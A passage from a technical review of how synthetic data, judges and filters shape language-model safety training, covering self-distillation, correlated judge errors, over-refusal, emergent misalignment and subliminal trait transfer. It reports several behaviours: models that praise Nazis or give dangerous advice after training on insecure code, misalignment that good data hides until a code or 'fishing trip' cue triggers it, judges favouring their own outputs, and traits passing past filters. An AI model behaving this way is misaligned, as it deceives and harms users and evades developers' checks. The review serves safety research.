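Training on the learner's own answers gave the best overall safety score for six of seven models. For the seventh, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training on STAR-1 improved safety more than training on its own answers, but also reduced its reasoning ability more. Size doesn't explain the difference. When Lee and colleagues swapped data between a Qwen and a DeepSeek model of similar size, the DeepSeek model became safer, but the Qwen model's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points.

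Llama Guard 3 both filtered the learner's training answers and judged the learner's answers to harmful test requests, so some of the improvement may come from the learner matching Llama Guard 3's mistakes.

Filtering without the instruction failed. Lee and colleagues sampled five ordinary answers to each request and kept the request only if all five were safe. A request that the learner answers safely 90% of the time survives this filter with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 40%, the probability is 1%. The filter therefore tends to remove the requests on which the learner most needs training, so the data are missing not at random. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the average rate of unsafe answers and needless refusals rose from 19.6% before this training to 21.3% after it. With the instruction, the rate was 4.5%.

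### Guidance that works, and guidance that narrows the learner

Examples sampled from the learner are on-policy, and examples from any other source are off-policy. Lee and colleagues sample from a frozen copy before training starts, so the examples gradually become off-policy as the learner changes. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, try to prevent this with a method called OPSA. The learner answers each request without guidance. A frozen copy, with guidance in its prompt, computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in the same answer. Training then moves the learner's probabilities toward the copy's.

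The method depends on guidance that changes the copy's behaviour. Before any training, Fu and colleagues measure this change with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests where the unguided answer is unsafe and the guided one is safe. They wrote 30 candidate instructions and used three of them to train each of three models, covering flip rates from 9% to 78%. In every model, instructions with higher flip rates led to fewer harmful answers after training. Three instructions per model is a small test, since any three would fall in the right order by chance one time in six.

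With the same requests and five learners, OPSA beat the frozen-copy approach by an average of 4.0 points on a combined safety score and 3.0 points on reasoning. But on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, refusals of one set of harmless requests rose from 7.6% to 20.8%, while harmful answers fell from 13.8% to 3.9%. OPSA also did worse on three of the five learners against an attack that keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the model's answers.

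Fu and colleagues attribute the gain to on-policy data, but their comparison changes other things too. OPSA learns from the copy's full probabilities instead of finished text, and it also guides the copy on harmless requests. They did find that the guided copy's corrections fall mostly in roughly the first ten tokens, where an answer starts with "Sure" or with a refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning trains evenly on the whole answer.

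A teacher with the same weights as the learner can still be a poor match once it has a constitution in its prompt. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of training to a small Qwen model that reads images. The model's score on one test of unsafe image requests rose from 68.6% to 99.5%, but judges found its answers more helpful than the original model's only 25% of the time. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and called them abusive, while the retrained model said it couldn't help.

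The retrained model learned its brevity and caution from the teacher rather than by copying the constitution's wording. Wen and colleagues found that the constitution had made the teacher write this way. Training then exaggerated the effect because it used KL(learner ‖ teacher), which heavily penalises the learner for anything the teacher would rarely write.

Their remedy is to first fine-tune the teacher, with the constitution in the prompt, on a mix of the original model's own answers and safe answers from stronger models. The original model has rewritten these safe answers, and they match its usual length. Judges then preferred the new learner for helpfulness 81% of the time and for safety 78% of the time. Leaving the original model's own answers out of the mix kept the safety gains but lowered the score on a test of visual mathematics from 72.7% to 64.6%. Fine-tuning the teacher for five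 passes through the data instead of two also did damage, lowering the learner's safety figure from 78% to 56%.

### A model that regenerates its own missing safety data

Fine-tuning a model on something as innocent as school mathematics can erode its safety training. Mixing the original safety examples back in would help, but developers rarely publish them. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, impute them by having the model write safety-related requests and then answer them. The divergence between the original and regenerated data splits exactly into two parts:

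KL(original data ‖ regenerated data) = KL(original requests ‖ regenerated requests) + average KL(original answers ‖ the model's answers)

The first part measures whether the model asks itself the right questions, and the second whether it answers them as its training data did.

OLMo 2 was the only model in the study whose original safety data was public, so the regenerated data could be compared with it directly. After fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, the model gave harmful answers 0.95% of the time. Mixing in the original data lowered this to 0.60%, and mixing in the regenerated data lowered it to 0.50%. BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset, raised it to 14.0%. Fang and colleagues blame noisy examples in such datasets, so the increase isn't purely due to a mismatch between models.

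The paper also describes the gap between original and regenerated requests as minimal, which seems too generous. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the regenerated requests scored 0.455 and the answers 0.646. Public datasets averaged 0.29 for requests and 0.24 for answers, so regeneration was clearly better, but whole kinds of request could still be missing at a score of 0.455.

The most useful result is that correcting the model's own unsafe answers worked better than removing them. On Llama 3, dropping the examples that a guard model flagged led to a harmful-answer rate of 4.99%, while correcting the flagged answers and keeping them led to 0.58%. Unsafe answers show where the model needs outside help, and dropping them removes the chance to train on corrected versions. The corrections also depend on what the guard model flags as unsafe. In one example, Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder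 for a crime novel. Fang and colleagues count this as a failure, though many people would consider it harmless. Their main tests measured harmful answers and task accuracy, not over-refusal.

### The value of data depends on the pair

Alemohammad and colleagues, whose small models improved by training on their own unprompted text, also tried text from other models. For a Qwen2.5 learner with half a billion parameters, its own text worked best, followed by text from a larger Qwen2.5 model and then text from the more capable Qwen3-8B. Text from a LLaMA model often did harm. A LLaMA learner gained no more from Qwen text than from its own, so the general quality of Qwen text doesn't explain these results.

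Likelihood under the learner did not predict any of these results. The Qwen learner's average surprise per token was 9.10 on its own text and 9.01 on LLaMA's, yet only its own text improved its reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that the learner's own safety answers were both the most predictable and usually the most effective. This seems to conflict with the Qwen result, but the texts in the Qwen and LLaMA comparison were far harder to predict than any of those safety answers. The two findings are compatible if a very surprising dataset is less likely to help, though an unsurprising one may not help either.

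These models were small and trained on general text, so the ranking may not hold for safety data or for large models. Alemohammad and colleagues suspect that related models push each other's parameters in more useful directions, but they didn't measure this.

### Choosing a generator

A generator similar to the learner writes in a way that disturbs the learner's other abilities less, but it also shares the learner's blind spots. Goel and colleagues found that strong models gained more from weak labellers whose initial mistakes differed from their own. Related models can also pass on traits that don't show in the text, and repeated rounds of self-training cause further problems.

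The experiments with self-written answers show only part of this drawback. In both Lee's and Fu's experiments, the learner wrote the answers, but the dataset already labeled which requests were harmful, and the instruction conveyed this to the learner. If the dataset had labeled a veiled stalking request as harmless, the learner would have received no such instruction, and only a filter could have caught a bad answer.

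It makes sense for people and unrelated models to choose the situations, label them and check the results, and for the learner to supply the wording. Running the experts' test cases with and without guidance, as before, shows whether the learner can do this. Suppose it fails on 40 of 200 harmful requests without guidance, and guidance fixes 34 of those failures. The flip rate is 17% of all the requests, but guidance fixed 85% of the failures. The second figure is better for comparing models, because a model that rarely fails can't have a high flip rate. The developer should also count the good answers that guidance spoils, especially helpful answers to harmless requests.

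If guidance fixes most failures, the learner's own guided answers are the natural first choice. If it fixes few, as might happen with the payroll folder, the developer needs a different generator or a person to write the answers, even if those answers suit the learner less well. The learner can then rewrite the outside answers in its own style, as in the method from Wen and colleagues, but someone has to check that the rewritten answers keep the correction. A pilot run should use the actual learner or a close relative, since the ranking of candidate generators may be different for a small model from another family.

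Signs of a bad match that appear soon after a pilot run include lower scores on mathematics or coding, shorter and more similar answers, and more refusals of harmless requests. Before training, the developer can check whether the learner already handled most of the examples that remain after filtering well, and whether it assigns much lower probability to the new answers than to its own.

None of these checks would reveal a generator that ignores context. To detect one, the developer can write pairs of requests that differ only in who is asking or why, and compare how much the answers differ within each pair in the trusted examples, the synthetic data and the trained learner. If nurses get an answer 80 percentage points more often than strangers in the trusted examples, but only 10 points more often in the synthetic data, the generator is ignoring most of the context that should decide the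 answer, and generating more examples the same way will make the learner worse.

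## Filtering out bad examples

Even a well-matched generator writes some bad examples, so developers usually have a judge score the output and drop whatever fails. The judge can be a program, a model or a person.

Let p(x, y) be the probability that the generator produces request x with answer y, and a(x, y) the chance that the judge accepts the pair. The examples that remain follow the distribution

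q(x, y) = p(x, y) × a(x, y) / A

where A is the share of all examples that the judge accepts. A filter can make an example more or less common, but it can't add one. If the generator never writes about payroll folders, p is zero for every payroll example, so q is zero too, however good the judge is.

Filtering also changes the mix of situations. Suppose a generator writes 900 refusals of poisoning requests and 100 payroll trajectories, and the judge accepts 90% of the refusals and 30% of the trajectories. Payroll trajectories then fall from 10% of the data to under 4%. The developer can restore the mix by generating more of them until enough pass, but should first read some of the rejected ones, because a low acceptance rate can mean that either the generator or the judge is weak on that kind of case.

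Selecting among a generator's answers can improve the data a lot when good answers are mixed in with bad ones. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of square tables of numbers. When the model kept 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the one it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time.

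### Errors that the judge shares

Suppose a generator gets 10% of its examples wrong, and the judge rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Of 1,000 examples, 20 wrong and 855 right ones remain, so 2.3% of the kept examples are wrong.

Now suppose half of the 100 errors come from a mistaken rule that the judge has also learned, such as "polite requests are harmless", so the judge never rejects those examples. All 50 of those errors remain after filtering, along with 10 of the other 50.

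| Filter | Wrong examples left | Right examples left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Judge that shares none of the errors | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Judge that shares half of the errors | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| The same judge, second pass | 52 | 812 | 6.0% |
| The same judge, third pass | 50 | 772 | 6.1% |

The later passes have an effect only if the judge decides afresh each time instead of repeating its earlier verdicts. Even then, the share of wrong examples is rising by the third pass, because the judge has already caught almost all the errors it can but still throws out 5% of the right examples. If the developer instead follows the first pass with a different judge that rejects 80% of all the wrong examples, only 1.5% of what remains is wrong.

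The acceptance rate does not reveal the shared errors. The judge that shares half of them accepts 91.5% of the examples, compared with 87.5% for the other judge, which makes the generator look better than it is.

### How good a judge has to be

Feng and colleagues worked out when a filter is good enough in a simplified setting. The examples come from two overlapping groups, the generator labels each one, and a simple linear classifier learns from the labels that the judge keeps. If φ is the share of right labels the judge keeps and ψ the share of wrong ones, the generator's error rate has to stay below

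p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

At this threshold, p*, half of the kept labels are wrong. With unlimited data, a learner below the threshold becomes as accurate as any classifier could be, while a learner above it learns the labels backwards. Without a filter, the threshold is 50%. For the judge that shares none of the errors, φ is 0.95 and ψ is 0.2, so p* is 83%. If the judge shares half of the errors, ψ rises to 0.6 and p* falls to 61%.

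By this standard, both judges are far more accurate than they need to be for a generator with a 10% error rate. That conclusion is reasonable if the errors are scattered, because the learner can average them out. But the formula uses one error rate for the whole dataset. If the generator mishandles every polite request for stalking advice and the judge accepts every one of those responses, the learner sees no correct examples of that kind to offset the wrong ones.

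The threshold predicted results outside the simplified setting. In the eigenvalue task, training on 10 million unfiltered examples, 50 times as many as the generator was trained on, produced a learner worse than the generator. Filtering with a perfect judge nearly doubled accuracy. The learner started to beat the generator when p* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a judge that keeps every right answer and a little over half of the wrong ones.

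A more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarise news articles, then compared ways of selecting summaries for training. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but the ones it selected were about as useful as a random selection. Training on Llama-2's selection produced a learner better than the generator. Each model selected the summaries it found most predictable, so the result may not carry over to a model that reads a rulebook and gives a verdict. Still, p* again ranked the selection methods correctly, so a developer learns more from measuring φ and ψ on a few trusted examples than from a judge's general reputation.

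### Judges related to the generator

Developers often use one company's best model both to write the data and to judge the results. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested how this affects the scores. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained separate learners on each set of answers, and asked the same three models to compare the learners.

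The leakage score measures how far each judge favours the learner trained on its own data. If GPT-4o gives its learner a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that same learner 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over the two judges. The table shows results for learners trained on GPT-4o and Gemini data.

| Relation between judge and generator | Leakage score |
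|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The generator had trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Where it did occur, style explained a good part of it. In a later test, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were not much better than chance at recognising their own learners' writing, so asking a judge whether it is biased does not protect against the effect. A developer who uses a judge related to one of the generators to compare candidate datasets may therefore pick that generator's dataset for its style.

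Those models date from 2024, but newer ones show a similar bias towards their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to have wrongly predicted a pass for its own code as for an unrelated model's. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8. On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically significant bias.

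Much of this apparent self-preference may come from uncertainty. Models tend to be unsure about questions they fail, so a judge might choose its own wrong answer no more often than it would choose another model's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier experiments and replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Pombal and colleagues report that some bias remains after they control for difficulty, so uncertainty probably doesn't explain all of it.

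A judge may let a bad example into the dataset because it favours the output of a related generator, or because it can't tell right from wrong on hard cases. An unrelated judge of the same ability would fix the favouritism, but a judge that can't assess hard cases has to be replaced with a stronger one or supplemented with a different kind of check.

### Panels of judges

Polling several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Using one model's answers to grade the others also penalised models more accurate than the judge, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the judge was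 mistaken. A weak judge can therefore remove some of a strong generator's best examples.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the overlap as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The next table shows panels that had to pick the better answer in each of 300 pairs from a safety dataset.

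| Panel | Average judge right | Majority right | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 68.0% | 1.4 |
| Five small open-weight models | 65% | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 67% | 71.3% | 3.1 |

Three leading models from three companies, with a correlation of 0.60, were equivalent to barely more than one judge, and their majority vote did slightly worse than the average member. With only 300 pairs, differences of two or three points between panels could be due to chance. On a general test with clearer answers, the same three models did best, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, so adding weaker judges for variety doesn't always help. Hossain and colleagues stress that n_eff measures the noise in the panel's average and doesn't predict the accuracy of its vote.

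Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models and cheaper "decision models" made correlated errors when they scored work against written criteria. Overly literal reading and similar training are possible causes, but the data could not distinguish between them.

### What different judges rest on

Programs and tests provide the most independent check, since they don't learn their standards from the same text as the generator. They can also take little compute. Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan (2026), in *Know When To Fold 'Em*, used simple rules to stop a model partway through writing a mathematics example when its arithmetic or formatting was bad. This saved 11% to 77% of the tokens without making the results less accurate. In safety data, a program can confirm that an agent asked before it deleted a folder.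 But it checks only what its author thought of, so it would pass an agent that asked before deleting the folder but had already emailed payroll records to a stranger.

Written rules cover more, and a lawyer can read the lists in the IBM policies from Baracaldo and colleagues to see what a verdict should be based on. But a model usually applies the rules, and it can misread them. On a set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference when a criterion described a fault than when it described a merit, and more when it concerned tone or emergency referrals than when it concerned accuracy. A list of things a reply can't contain describes only faults, so verdicts based on one probably need more checking.

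A judge trained on people's preferences can learn standards that nobody wrote down, including bad ones, and the developer has no list of them to inspect. This may be why Anthropic's preference model chose worse training examples than a judge that was asked one narrow question.

People can notice a problem that no rule mentions and ask a colleague about it, but they are slow, and reviewers who use the same rulebook share its mistakes. It makes sense to run programs on everything, have a model apply the written rules to what passes, and have people review only a random sample and the cases where the judges disagree. The random sample is essential because it can catch errors that all the judges share, which don't show up as disagreements.

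### Filters that reward caution

A judge that checks only for harmful content will pass every refusal, including refusals of harmless requests. This over-refusal was well known before most current models existed. Two early benchmarks, XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024), measured it using harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Suppose a generator answers 70% of such requests helpfully and refuses 30%. The judge passes 98% of the refusals but only 60% of the helpful answers, because words like "kill" and "poison" count against them. Of 1,000 examples, 294 refusals and 420 helpful answers remain, so refusals make up 41% of the filtered data.

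Choosing the best of several answers is worse if the judge always prefers a refusal. If the generator refuses 30% of the time and writes four answers to each request, the chance that at least one is a refusal is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A developer who adds 1,000 harmless contrast requests to reduce over-refusal could end up with about 760 examples that teach the model to over-refuse.

The judge therefore needs a label for whether each request is harmful before it scores the answer, and it should reject needless refusals as firmly as harmful answers. Someone has to supply these labels, and they matter most for borderline requests, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, because a cautious judge and a cautious generator will both favor refusing. The developer should also report acceptance rates separately for refusals and helpful answers, since a single figure hides the shift from 30% to 41%.

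When harmful answers fall, needless refusals often rise, as happened when Fu and colleagues retrained the smallest Qwen3 model. Anyone who tuned a filter on harmful answers alone would miss the added refusals and consider such a result a complete success.

### How much the remaining errors matter

Emergent misalignment is the main reason to doubt that a small share of bad examples is tolerable, even among many good ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

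Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. This is a problem for filters, which tend to miss subtle errors. Inside GPT-4o, the researchers found a pattern of activity associated with the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better. They suggest that a model can fit bad advice by acting more like a character who would give it, and that it then picks up the character's other habits.

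Researchers have also mixed bad examples into good data to see how many it takes to affect a model. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added wrong medical answers to an ordinary instruction dataset and tested whether models trained on the mixture stated facts honestly under pressure.

| Study | Model | Share of bad examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75% insecure code | Mild broad misalignment |
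| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 25% subtly wrong health advice | Mild broad misalignment |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 1% wrong medical answers | Honesty score down 25% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1% wrong medical answers | Honesty score down 8% |

The studies measured different things, so the 1% and the 25% don't contradict each other. Smaller effects also appear with less bad data than the OpenAI figures suggest. At 5% bad data, the "dubious character" pattern was already more active, although the model scored zero on the misalignment test. Hu and colleagues' results are noisy, though. On a separate deception test, Llama did slightly better with 5% bad data than with none, and clear harm appeared only at about 30%.

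Removing only some of the bad examples may not help much. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that reducing the share of bad examples from 50% brought only marginal gains in honesty, though it still recommends keeping the share as low as possible.

Some bad examples also influence a model far more than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. They next removed a fifth of the data, chosen in different ways, and trained again.

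| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The fifth that a safety classifier rated most harmful | about 45% |
| The fifth with the most estimated influence on the misbehaviour | about 40% |
| The fifth with the least estimated influence | almost 55% |

The classifier could tell bad advice from good almost perfectly. But when all the examples were bad, its harm ratings were a poor guide to which ones to remove first. Estimating each example's influence on the model works better but is harder, since it requires the gradients of a model that has already gone wrong, and the most influential examples differ between models.

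Training on a random 5% of the bad advice alone, about 300 examples, did as much damage as training on the full set, while 1% was not enough in a single pass. The OpenAI mixture with 5% bad examples also contained 300 of them, out of 6,000, but the model still passed the test. The models differ, but the good examples in the mixture seem to limit the effect.

Mixing in good examples may only hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they asked for answers in a code template, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. They trained another version on recipes, and the 20% that involved fish contained poison. It responded normally to someone bored on a road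 trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip.

The same doubt applies to repairs. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model, as measured by their test questions, with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 good chat examples, but misalignment still returned when the prompt looked like code.

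Researchers disagree about how deep emergent misalignment goes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) switched a model back and forth between bad and good data. Misalignment jumped as soon as the bad data started and fell soon after the good data returned, which could mean that it is a brittle surface effect. The form of the data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written texts about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, while synthetic questions and answers based on the same texts did. Most synthetic safety data is also written as questions and answers, so this finding offers its developers little reassurance.

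All of these experiments used deliberately bad answers. The errors left in a safety dataset are more likely to be needless refusals or naive answers to veiled requests, which may or may not have the same effect. The fish recipe results suggest that where the errors fall matters as much as how many there are. Scattered errors give the learner no cue for when to behave badly. Errors that a judge shares with the generator all involve the same kind of request, so a learner could behave well in general but badly whenever a request is polite, for example. To look for these errors, a developer can sort the kept examples by kind of request and have people read a few dozen of each, starting with the kinds that the judge almost never rejects.

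## Flaws that pass from generator to learner through clean-looking data

A filter can only reject flaws that are visible in the examples. In subliminal learning, a generator passes a trait to a learner through examples that show no sign of the trait, so even a perfect judge would accept them all.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described the effect. In its best-known experiment, a system prompt told a model that it loved owls, and the model then continued lists of random numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure. A program discarded every answer containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A fresh copy of the model, without the animal prompt, then trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Finally, the researchers asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

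*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, learners trained on the owl lover's numbers chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Control learners were trained on the output of a generator that wasn't prompted to love owls, to check that number lists alone don't change the answer. Cloud and colleagues also had generators write code and worked solutions to math problems. Traits passed through both, though how well depended on the trait.

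Cloud and colleagues also trained learners on numbers from a generator that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. The learners became misaligned even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the data.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that when Cloud and colleagues gave the data to other models, none could identify the trait from it. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Later work, including *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), still describes transfer as most consistent when generator and learner derive from the same model.

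The owl experiment follows the same steps as the methods that put a constitution in the generator's prompt and delete it before training. Developers want the learner to pick up the effect of the constitution, but the learner may also pick up side effects that reading the answers may not reveal.

### Why imitation pulls a learner towards its generator

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give its core in a few symbols. Let Δ be the change in the generator's weights as it learned the trait, starting from weights that the learner shares. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The generator's outputs then differ from the learner's by about JΔ, and one training step that brings the learner's outputs closer to the generator's changes the learner's weights by

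step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. To see whether this step points towards the generator, take its dot product with Δ:

Δ · step = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the generator. It points partly towards the generator whenever the trait has changed the outputs the learner is copying, whatever their subject.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and outputs their sum. Learning the trait moves the generator's weights to 3 and −1, so its output rises to 2. A learner that starts from the same weights and trains until its output is also 2 ends with weights of 1 and 1. Its second weight has moved away from the generator's, but its overall distance from the generator has fallen from 3.2 to 2.8.

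If the generator acquired its trait through a small training step, the learner's training step also tends to make the learner better at the generator's original task. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* for an image classifier trained without labels.

The theorem assumes that both models start from the same weights, that the changes are small enough for J to stay nearly constant, and that the learner takes a single step. Real training takes thousands of steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested multi-step training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The generator learned to read digits. The learner started from the same weights and trained only to match the generator's three spare outputs on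 images of random noise, yet it read 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

On 78% of the steps, the learner's update pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit reading. The average alignment was tiny, a cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that lay along that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, while the learner matched the spare outputs as well as before.

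A flaw doesn't always pass to a learner that shares the generator's starting weights. Zhang and Chen trained a generator to confuse trousers with sandals, then had a learner with the same starting weights copy only its outputs for digits. In a small fully connected network, the learner confused trousers with sandals 41% as often as the generator did. In two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the learner, because the digit outputs revealed too little of the change in the generator's weights.

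The theorem also doesn't fully explain the owl experiment. A generator that only has a prompt about owls has the same weights as the learner, so Δ is zero. Something else must explain how the prompt's effect ends up in the learner's weights.

### Three explanations from 2026

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the trait prompt acts like a steering vector. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model reads text, to push its behaviour in one direction. They measured the average shift in activations that the prompt caused in the generator and the average shift that training caused in the learner. The two shifts pointed in similar directions.

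They then tested whether these shifts cause the trait to pass. Adding the learner's shift to the original model gave it much of the trait without any training, and undoing the shift in the trained learner removed over half of the trait. When they cancelled the generator's shift while it wrote its numbers, leaving the prompt in place, almost none of the trait passed to the learner. The account also helps predict which traits pass. Across 16 animals, learners generally acquired the ones whose vectors most changed the model's stated preferences, and the four whose vectors had no effect did not pass at all.

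Hadley and Gultepe asked why number lists would carry a model's traits. The link between a trait and the numbers might be meaningful. For example, a model with a preference for cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. The link might also be an accident of the model's particular weights. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both generator and learner. Noise should weaken meaningful links and create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, which supports the accidental explanation. That explanation would also account for why traits pass less easily between unrelated models, since those models don't share the same accidental links.

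Nief and colleagues call the effect an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA. This cheap method freezes a model's original weights W₀ and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million values. At rank r = 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 64,000 values. The constant α sets the size of the correction. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a generator that favored wolves. The Qwen model named wolves 9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, had no effect on the animal preferences they tested, and Blank and colleagues found the same.

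Later experiments contradict the strong form of this claim. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, tuned the rate for each rank, and models trained at low ranks picked up the trait from 10,000 examples. Those trained at high ranks needed more data. With 250,000 examples the trait passed at every rank, and ordinary fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew towards a million examples. Repeating the same 10,000 examples 40 times was a poor substitute for new ones.

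In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also got transfer with ordinary fine-tuning in Pythia, a small model. They used the simplest training algorithm, which Blank and colleagues had found did not work. They then tested whether the generator and learner need the same starting weights. The table shows how often a learner's probability of naming the generator's animal rose above that of every control learner, and how much it typically rose in those runs.

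| Generator and learner | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
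| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these shares is well above chance, so shared starting weights aren't necessary for transfer. Transfer was much stronger, though, when generator and learner came from the same model. Sharing only the starting weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. Some of the largest effects between different Pythia models came from training long enough to damage the learner's general language ability.

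### Can they all be right?

The explanations are mostly compatible, as long as none is treated as the only one. The theorem explains why copying pulls a learner towards a generator with the same starting weights. Hadley and Gultepe's noise experiment suggests why outputs unrelated to the generator's trait can still reveal it, and the steering vector describes what the learner acquires, at least in some models. Transfer between unrelated models doesn't refute the theorem, which only gives conditions under which a pull must exist. But it does mean that shared weights can't explain every instance of transfer.

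How often a generator uses each number may explain part of the rest. Tang and colleagues replaced a generator's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies. In Pythia, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained, but in OLMo only 5 to 36% did. Cloud and colleagues had also found that shuffling the numbers across answers greatly reduced transfer in an OpenAI model. The property of the data that causes transfer therefore seems to differ between models.

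Studies still conflict on whether learners come to resemble a steering vector when their generator got its trait from a prompt. Hadley and Gultepe found that such learners acquired the preference but not the resemblance, which appeared only when the researchers had used a steering vector to give the generator its trait. Blank and colleagues did find the resemblance in learners of prompted generators. The two teams used different models and built their vectors differently. Hadley and Gultepe made their "cat" vector by asking a model to talk about cats, while Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the trait prompt itself caused. A learner might copy that shift without resembling a vector like the "cat" one. However, this difference doesn't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on the prompted data. Blank and colleagues say that their account leaves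 part of the effect unexplained.

### Ordinary text and agent data

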